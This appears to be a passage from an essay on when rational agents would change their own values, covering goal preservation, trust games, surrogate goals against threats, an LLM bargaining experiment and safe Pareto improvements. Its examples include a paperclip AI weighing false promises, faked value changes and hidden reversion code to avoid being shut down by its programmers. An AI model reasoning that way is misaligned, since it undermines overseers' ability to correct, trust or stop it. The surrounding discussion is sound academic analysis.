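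The agent takes the pill only because it has no other way to influence Tuesday's choice. If it could rewrite its decision rule instead, it could win the same money without changing what it wants. Either way, it judges the change by its current utility function. Hibbard cites a similar conclusion by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose "Gödel machine" rewrites its program only after proving the rewrite is beneficial. As Hibbard quotes him, the machine will rewrite its utility function only if it can prove that this is useful "according to the present utility function". Usually it won't find such a proof, but a predictor might make one possible.

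### Giving weight to past and future values

Why should only the agent's current values count? If it takes the pill on Monday, the self that lives with the result on Tuesday will have different values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values change over time should decide by a weighted average of her past, present and future utility functions:

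*U* = *w*₁ × past utility + *w*₂ × present utility + *w*₃ × future utility

The weights add up to 1. A realistic agent puts all the weight on its present values, and a hedonistic agent puts all of it on its future values.

Giving weight to an agent's later values has some appeal. Suppose a 20-year-old despises comfort and could sign a contract that stops him from ever owning a house. He knows that he will want one at 50. If only his current values count, and they include no concern for what he will want later, he has no reason to hesitate. It seems strange that his younger self should decide everything just because he is the one signing. A defender of current values can answer that most 20-year-olds do care whether their later selves get what they want. But then the later self's interests count only if the younger self happens to care about them.

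Pettigrew's proposal can require an agent that can choose its future values to exchange its goal for an easier one, even if it cares only slightly about its future self. In the version of the pill case with the coin, suppose the agent gives its future self a weight of *w* and its present self the rest. Refusing the pill is worth 501,000 to both selves. Taking it is worth 500,000 to the present self and 1,001,000 to the future self, so the weighted average is 500,000 + 501,000*w*. The agent should therefore take the pill if *w* is more than about 0.2%.

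This calculation depends on how much satisfying the new goal is worth compared with money. If satisfying that goal were worth only $100,000, the agent should refuse the pill whatever weight it gave its future self. We can't derive the right figure from either utility function, because each has an arbitrary zero point and unit. Averaging the two therefore requires some further way to compare them. Judging by current values alone avoids this problem because it requires only one scale.

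Giving weight to *past* values affects Newcomb's problem differently. Suppose the player acquired a liking for one-boxing, worth $5,000 to her, before the prediction, and that on Tuesday she gives her past self's values a weight of *v*. Her past self wanted only money, and both selves value a dollar equally. Taking one box costs her $1,000 by both sets of values, but the liking now counts for only $5,000(1 − *v*), so she will take one box if *v* is less than 80%. If the liking is worth only $1,001, she will take one box only if *v* is less than about 0.1%. MacIntosh's advice to change as little as possible would then fail, because even a very small weight on her old values would make her take both boxes, and a good predictor would foresee it. To be sure of the million, she would need a stronger liking or a smaller *v*.

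### The timing objection

Even if only an agent's current values count, they might not *require* the agent to keep them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality*, someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can meet this standard while abandoning its ends.

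They call this kind of rationality "means-rationality", and distinguish it from "ends-rationality", which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents with any ends. But in their view, an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails, it no longer has that goal.

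In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night, she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday, a friend offers her cake and she declines. Declining doesn't go against her goal, since she no longer has it, and nobody offered her cake on Monday.

The obvious reply is that she went wrong on Monday night. In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic makes this reply using a simplified version of another example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button. The critic concludes that she is irrational at that moment.

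Southan and colleagues call this the "delay objection". They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal. But they make an exception when the means you will lack is having the goal, because then you never fail to achieve a goal while you have it. The critic answers that it is irrational to fail to take the necessary means to your goal, no matter when the goal goes unachieved. This seems right. A woman who throws away her only parachute an hour before she has to jump is irrational when she throws it away, even if she will have forgotten by the time she jumps that she wanted to live.

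Another commenter, Petr, thought the paper must be describing an extremely short-sighted agent. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips in two ways, one of which also replaces its goal with making cakes. An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer either, but one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime will avoid the act that changes its goal. Someone else added that looking two steps ahead is usually enough to give an agent a reason to keep its goal, unless the new goal would lead to the same acts, an exception that Everitt and colleagues' theorem allows.

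Southan denied that the argument depends on short-sightedness. He suggested that an agent might look ahead and evaluate the future by its current goal, but treat the failure of that goal as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has the goal. When Petr compared the argument to the theorem in which hedonistic agents change their utility functions, Southan denied that it was about such agents.

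This would be a fourth way to value the future, and its results depend on whether we count failures or successes. If Ronya wants to avoid refusing cake, she can expect no relevant failures whether she keeps that goal or abandons it, because she will either eat the cake or have stopped caring. But if she counts each cake she eats as a success, keeping her goal gives her one success on Tuesday and abandoning it gives her none. In ordinary expected utility theory, scoring a refusal as −1 and a cake as 0 is equivalent to scoring them as 0 and 1. Southan's agent would treat the two scales differently, so Southan needs a reason to prefer the one that counts only failures. He did say that cake wasn't the best example for his argument.

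Seth Herd, another participant, objected that an agent that cares so little about what happens to its goal doesn't really have one. If he told his boss that he had a goal of finishing a report but no desire to finish it, he would be more or less lying. Southan thinks of a goal more broadly, as an end an agent intends to bring about, and he doesn't want to assume that a superintelligence would care about its ends as people do. He agreed that this part of the argument needed more work. Such goals may be possible, but in a theory of expected utility, an agent's values are supposed to guide its choices about the future, including choices about itself.

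In the same discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that doing so is usually rational. He disputes only the claim that failing to preserve a goal is irrational. He also finds it plausible that the AI systems people build will protect their goals, for example because their designers make them care about the future the way humans do. But this is a prediction about particular kinds of agent, and the original argument was supposed to cover all agents.

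Another possible reply doesn't require us to find the moment when Ronya or Marian goes wrong. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone may be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment during it. For example, a person who wants to write a book might never write it, even though she had a good reason to do something else each day. This idea can apply to goal preservation even if neither philosopher had that in mind. If Tenenbaum is right, Southan and colleagues can't show that abandoning a goal is rational just by showing that it isn't irrational at any particular time.

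If the timing objection succeeds, then on Southan and colleagues' view means-rationality can require an agent to change its values but never to keep them. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem wants money but refuses the pill before the predictor examines her. She still wants money on Tuesday, when she takes both boxes and almost certainly leaves with only $1,000. She has failed to take an effective means to a goal she had all along, so she has made a mistake even by their standard. If she had taken the pill, they couldn't accuse her of one.

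## When other agents can see and exploit what an agent values

Like a predictor that reads values, people who are deciding whether to lend money, sign a contract or start a fight try to work out what the other party wants. Omohundro's third exception to goal preservation covers such cases. Miller and colleagues quote his example of an agent that wants to deter an attack. The agent could add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show its opponent the change. As in the deterrence dilemma, this only helps if the opponent believes the desire is real.

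Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an agent would want to change its utility function:

1. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition gives an agent a reason to change its values, and the other two explain when it is likely to have that reason. An agent would gain little by making itself more agreeable if it could overpower everyone, and nothing if no one could see its values.

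As with the predictor that reads values, the agent can't always get the same benefit by changing only its behaviour. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain who can scan your brain and will shoot you, then destroy everything you care about, unless you change your utility function.

They also imagine an artificial agent that cares only about making paperclips. Its programmers are worried about what it might do and could turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would probably realise that it would break the promise once it stopped fearing them. It also considers pretending to change, but decides they are too likely to catch it. So it gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turn it off.

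### A trust game

The value of changing is easier to calculate in a small game with invented payoffs. The first player decides whether to trust the second. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, the second player can share, so that each gets 5, or keep everything, so that she gets 10 and he loses 5.

A second player who follows CDT and wants only money will keep everything. The first player foresees this and doesn't trust her, so both get nothing. Now suppose she acquires a conscience, and keeping the money would make her feel guilt as bad for her as losing *g*. Keeping is then worth 10 − *g*, so she will share if *g* is more than 5. If the first player can see this, he trusts her and she gets 5 instead of 0. She is better off by her original values, and she never feels the guilt because she never cheats.

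In practice, the first player has to rely on imperfect signals. Suppose 20% of second players have a conscience, and the first player sees a signal that correctly identifies 90% of each kind. Out of 100 second players, 18 of the 20 honest ones will seem honest, and so will 8 of the 80 dishonest ones. Someone who seems honest has an 18 in 26 chance of being honest, or 69%. Since the first player stands to gain or lose the same amount, he should trust someone if this chance is above 50%. If the signal is right only 70% of the time, 14 honest and 24 dishonest players will seem honest. The chance falls to 37%, and he shouldn't trust anyone.

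| Accuracy of the signal | Chance that someone who seems honest is honest | First player's average gain from trusting her | Second player's average with a conscience | Second player's average without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 69% | 1.92 | 4.50 | 1 |
| 70% | 37% | −1.32, so he refuses | 0 | 0 |

With the 90% signal, a conscience adds 3.50 to a second player's average payoff. With the 70% signal it adds nothing, but if more second players were honest, say half, the first player would trust those who seemed honest, and second players would average 3.50 with a conscience and 3 without one. When first players trust only people who seem honest, a conscience raises the average payoff if the signal is right more than two-thirds of the time.

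An FDT agent who wanted only money could also earn trust here if the first player could predict her choice well enough. But if he looks only for signs of a conscience, such as a tendency to blush, her willingness to share won't help her, because he is responding to her values rather than her choice.

### Whether a self-interested person would want a conscience

The economist Robert Frank raised this question in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), a paper on how tastes might develop because they help people cooperate. He pointed out that a blush may give away a lie and cause great embarrassment, but being a known blusher can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other.

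In *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of Frank's paper, 鵜野 (2021) compares a conscience with the economist Thomas Schelling's solution to a kidnapping problem. A kidnapper has second thoughts and wants to free his victim, who promises not to go to the police. Neither believes the promise, because she will have no reason to keep it once she is free. She could solve the problem by confessing to a crime of her own, or committing one in front of him, so that he could expose her if she talked. This would give her a reason to stay silent without changing what she values. A strong aversion to breaking promises would also work, if he could see that she had it.

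Despite the title of Frank's paper, nobody in his model chooses a utility function. People are honest or dishonest by nature, and the type that does better materially becomes more common. Two people can form a full partnership, in which either could cheat, or a limited one that requires no trust. In a version for which 鵜野 gives numbers, the payoffs rise in equal steps, so we can set them as follows:

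- 4 for cheating an honest partner
- 3 for each of two honest partners
- 2 for each of two cheats, or for anyone in a limited partnership
- 1 for an honest person whose partner cheats

Everyone gives off signals, such as tone of voice or facial expression, that others can score for trustworthiness. Honest people score higher on average, but luck also affects the scores. In 鵜野's version, dishonest people score between 0 and 4 and honest people between 1 and 5, so anyone who scores above 4 must be honest. People end up with partners whose scores are close to their own.

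When almost everyone is dishonest, honest people will form full partnerships only with people who score above 4. About 14% of honest people score this highly and get 3, while everyone else gets 2. Honest people average 2.14 and dishonest people average 2, so honesty spreads. When almost everyone is honest, anyone who scores above 1 can find a partner who trusts them, including about 86% of dishonest people. Dishonest people then average 3.72 and honest people average 3, so dishonesty spreads. The population should therefore settle at some mixture of the two. If the signals were perfect and took no effort to observe, honest people would replace all the dishonest ones.

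When honest people are rare, they can become more common only because of the few signals that nobody can fake. The trust game has no such signals, so even if first players can judge honesty with 90% accuracy, they won't trust someone who seems honest unless more than 10% of second players are honest. Having a conscience therefore doesn't benefit second players when very few of them have one.

In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari used a similar approach to explain why people return favours and punish unfair treatment. They assumed that people act on their preferences, but that material success determines which preferences spread. Someone who wants to punish unfairness even when it leaves her worse off can prosper if others know this and treat her better.

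Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) how much such results depend on whether players can see each other's preferences. If they always can, a stable outcome has to be materially efficient, meaning no other way of playing would make them all better off. If they never can, a stable outcome has to be one that purely self-interested players could also reach, with each making the best material response to the other. In the game with the prisoner and her clone, both would then confess, because a hidden preference for silence would lengthen a prisoner's sentence without making anyone else more likely to stay silent.

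All these models measure success in material terms, whatever people come to care about. Someone with a conscience may not regard a missed opportunity to cheat as a loss. An agent deciding whether to change itself judges the change by its present utility function instead of by material success.

### The costs of being easy to read

An agent can be worse off if it makes itself unable to lie, even if everyone knew beforehand that it could. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Its enemy will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if he can't tell which it is. If the agent can lie, nothing it says will convince him, so he always raids the fields. If it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is. When the agent says nothing, the enemy will infer that the castle is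 weak and destroy it, so the agent will lose the castle half the time. The agent is better off with the ability to lie if a raid harms it less than half as much as losing the castle.

A useful change can also backfire when others make it. Suppose two agents have to divide $100, and neither gets anything unless they agree. An agent that would hate to get less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. But if it meets another agent with the same aversion, both will get nothing.

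Other agents know that faking a change of values, as with the dud pill, is often the best option, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might really change its values but hide a virus near its code to change them back later. The new self wouldn't want its values changed back, so it would spend resources searching for the virus. Its partners would also worry about the virus, which would make the original change less valuable.

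A good reputation is also less reassuring when an agent can change its values. After breaking a promise, the agent could restore its reputation by giving itself a visible hatred of breaking promises, so it would have less to lose by cheating. If others know that the agent could easily make itself honest, they may take its failure to do so as a sign that it plans to cheat.

### Pressure to change

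Agents that will change their values under threat give others a reason to threaten them. A villain who can scan an agent's brain has more to gain from threatening one that judges each change of values on its merits than one that never changes its values. Once he has made the threat, the agent may be right to give in and still wish he had expected it to refuse.

A series of such changes can end disastrously by an agent's original standards, even if the agent had good reasons for each one. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one agent wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. To form an alliance, both come to value the two things equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and will go to war unless they adopt its values. War would leave them with 10 million of each item, while giving in would lead to 30 million thumbtacks and no paperclips. They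 give in because they value both items equally, and 30 million is more than 20 million. As a result, the agent that originally wanted only paperclips comes to hate them.

Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent first changes its values, it could also acquire a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its *original* values. With this safeguard, it would have refused the third agent's demand. But the safeguard protects only paperclips, not thumbtacks, so the ally may trust the agent less.

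A simpler policy would be for the agent to refuse every change to its values. This would stop threats aimed at those values, if the people making the threats knew about the policy. But the agent would also lose the benefits of changing its values in the trust game, and it would still be open to threats that demanded money instead.

An agent could protect its money by coming to hate giving in to threats, as Schwarz's proud man does. But the change may come too late if, as in Retro Blackmail, the blackmailer relies on an earlier copy of the agent. It is also hard to specify what the agent should hate. Someone who won't accept less than $80 of the $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but Miller and colleagues ask how to distinguish him from someone who insists on $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

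Changes that make threats less profitable, which Baumann calls "threatener-hostile" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, carry a further danger. People who live by making threats might punish an agent for adopting such a change, to discourage others. They would aim the punishment at something the agent already cared about, so that it would hurt.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann instead proposes that the agent start caring about something it has never valued, so that threats will target that. In his example, a woman who might face death threats comes to care intensely about keeping a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar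 Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently came up with something similar.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. A rival demands that a business owner leave a local market, and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business if he refuses. The owner could make the artificial agent that negotiates for him care as much about the rival burning $100 as it does about the adverts. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead. Burning it would cost her the same as the adverts and do the owner no harm.

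To compare this with refusing all threats, suppose leaving the market would cost the owner $1,000 and earn the rival $1,000, and the adverts would cost him $5,000. His agent gives in 60% of the time, perhaps because it sometimes thinks the rival is bluffing. Whenever it refuses, she carries out her threat.

| Agent | Owner's average loss | Rival's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | $2,600 | $560 |
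| Agent with a surrogate goal, which the rival targets | $600 | $560 |
| Agent that never gives in, and the rival knows it | $0 | $0 |
| Agent that never gives in, but the rival threatens it anyway | $5,000 | −$100 |

Never giving in is best if it reliably prevents threats. But if there is more than a 12% chance that the rival will threaten the agent anyway, the owner would do better with the surrogate goal. The surrogate goal also doesn't leave the rival worse off, so she has no reason to punish him for adopting it. The owner can combine the two approaches, and Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for the other measures will target the surrogate.

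The surrogate goal has to be credible, and it shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it, so Baumann chose something as rare as a platinum sphere of an exact size. He also suggests a "dormant" goal, so that the woman would object to a sphere only if someone made it to carry out a threat, but the agent then needs to tell threats from ordinary trade.

Ideally, the surrogate threat is exactly as attractive to make as the original. If it is less attractive, people will keep making the original threat, and if it is more attractive, the agent will face more threats. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann) lists as one of the main obstacles that each side may not know how the two threats compare for the other. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows the downsides of each threat for her, such as damage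 to her reputation. One rival might find burning money embarrassing, while another might worry more about a lawsuit over the adverts.

Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal wouldn't be stable. Once the woman really cares about platinum spheres, she has the same reason to guard against threats about spheres as she once had to guard against death threats. She could adopt a second surrogate goal, and then a third. Or she might want to stop caring about spheres, so that nobody could use them against her. Baumann replied that she could come to value keeping her modified utility function, though he admitted it isn't clear how to arrange this. A complete ban on changes might prevent some that she would later have good reason to make.

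Baumann thinks this problem wouldn't arise for an agent that uses updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT in which an agent chooses a policy for responding to everything it might observe. Such an agent could treat threats about spheres as seriously as death threats without ever having to care about spheres, because doing so is the best policy by its original values.

### Surrogate goals in language models

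Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and asked models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus whether they would give in. Some models tended never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote instructions to make the models' default behaviour more varied and to stop them from giving in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

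Explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked best, closely followed by a method with three separate steps. In this method, the model first decides whether it faces a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In another 1,216 scenarios, where a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, the method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. But GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, which left usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

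These experiments tested only the target of the threats. They didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it, which must happen for the owner to benefit. The models also had only two possible responses. A real business might answer the attack adverts with adverts of its own, but there is no obvious equivalent response when a rival burns her money.

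A mentalist could reasonably say that, in the three-step method, the owner has given the agent a new rule for responding to threats rather than new values. The agent cares about burning money only when someone threatens to do it, and even then it acts as though the threat were about something else. A new rule should be enough for the rival, who only needs to know how likely the agent is to give in. In the trust game, by contrast, a first player who relies on blushes needs the second player to have a real conscience, or at least a perfect imitation of one.

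### Improving a conflict without predicting it

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is *safe* if the players can be sure of this without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. They could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a player who already expects the other to swerve would refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead have the players first commit to how they will act on each possible result, then write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper.

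| What they choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs when they use the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the original game, player 2 can also concede completely, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and her 0. She would never do this on her own, since swerving is always better for her. But under one of the commitments, if only player 1 writes "dare", she concedes and he pays her 3, leaving him with 5 and her with 3. Under another, if both write "dare", they use a lottery in which both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

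Every result is at least as good for both players as the corresponding result in the original game, so they should agree to use the papers as long as they expect to make the same choices as before. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explicitly assumes a formal version of this expectation, namely that games with the same structure and no clearly inferior acts have corresponding outcomes.

Expected utility maximisers have no reason to dare more often when the payoff for a collision is −2 instead of −9, though real people may well do so. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which changes only the zero point and the unit. In both games, a player should dare if she thinks there is less than a one in six chance that the other player will.

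Recent work has extended the idea. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players use computer programs that can "renegotiate". When two such programs meet, they can replace a wasteful result with one that is better for both players. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who has to choose which game other people will play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add commitments to destroy money, pay each other or make contracts with outsiders. They find that, with outside contracts, safe improvements exist in nearly every game where the players' total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, their methods produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did.

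These players bind themselves without changing their values, so they don't have to care about platinum spheres. Their commitments have to be enforceable, and when several safe improvements are available, the players may still disagree about which to use. But if they can make such commitments, they can avoid much of the damage from a conflict.

### Whether competition would make values converge

If changing its values can help an agent get along with others, strong competition might force every agent to make much the same changes. Miller and colleagues argue that this could happen to artificial agents if many of them compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, all of them have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition.

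In their example, each agent meets a randomly chosen partner every day. The two can cooperate reliably only if their utility functions show that they intend to. An agent gives a share *p* of its utility function to influencing others in this way, and the rest to its original goals. Agents with a higher *p* get more resources. If those with too few resources die, the survivors will have a *p* close to 1. If there is also a single best utility function for influencing others, the survivors will all have nearly the same utility function.

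This would be a counterexample to a strong version of the "orthogonality thesis", the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a 2020 preprint, stated without qualification that an agent in such an environment will abandon almost all of its original utility function. The published version adds "under certain plausible conditions" and stresses that convergence on a single utility function is only a possibility.

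The caution seems right, because the best values to have may depend on everyone else's. Miller and colleagues mention aggressive agents, which do well against passive ones but waste resources fighting each other. Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 10. Two passive agents split it, an aggressive agent takes it all from a passive one, and two aggressive agents lose 5 each. An agent therefore does better by being aggressive when the others are passive, and by being passive when the others are aggressive. The two kinds do equally well when half of the agents are aggressive, so competition preserves both. Frank's mixture of honest and dishonest people is another example.

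The fourth condition is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Agents that can show each other their values and make credible promises seem well placed to agree on a maximum for *p*, which would let them all keep more of their original goals. Miller and colleagues recognise this and add that observable values would make cheating easier to detect, but they reply that an agent might still cheat by making a change that only one neighbour could see. That is possible, but the argument then requires agents to see each other's values well enough to trust each other, yet not well enough to enforce a limit on *p*.

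Even if *p* approached 1, the agents could still use their spare resources very differently. Miller and colleagues' paperclip maker ends up giving paperclips only a small weight, but it still uses resources on them that could have supported trillions of long and happy human lives. It would probably never reduce that weight to zero, since it would have protected it when it first changed its values.

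If other agents care only about whether a partner will cooperate, an agent could earn their trust with a reliable decision rule or an enforceable commitment, without changing its goals.
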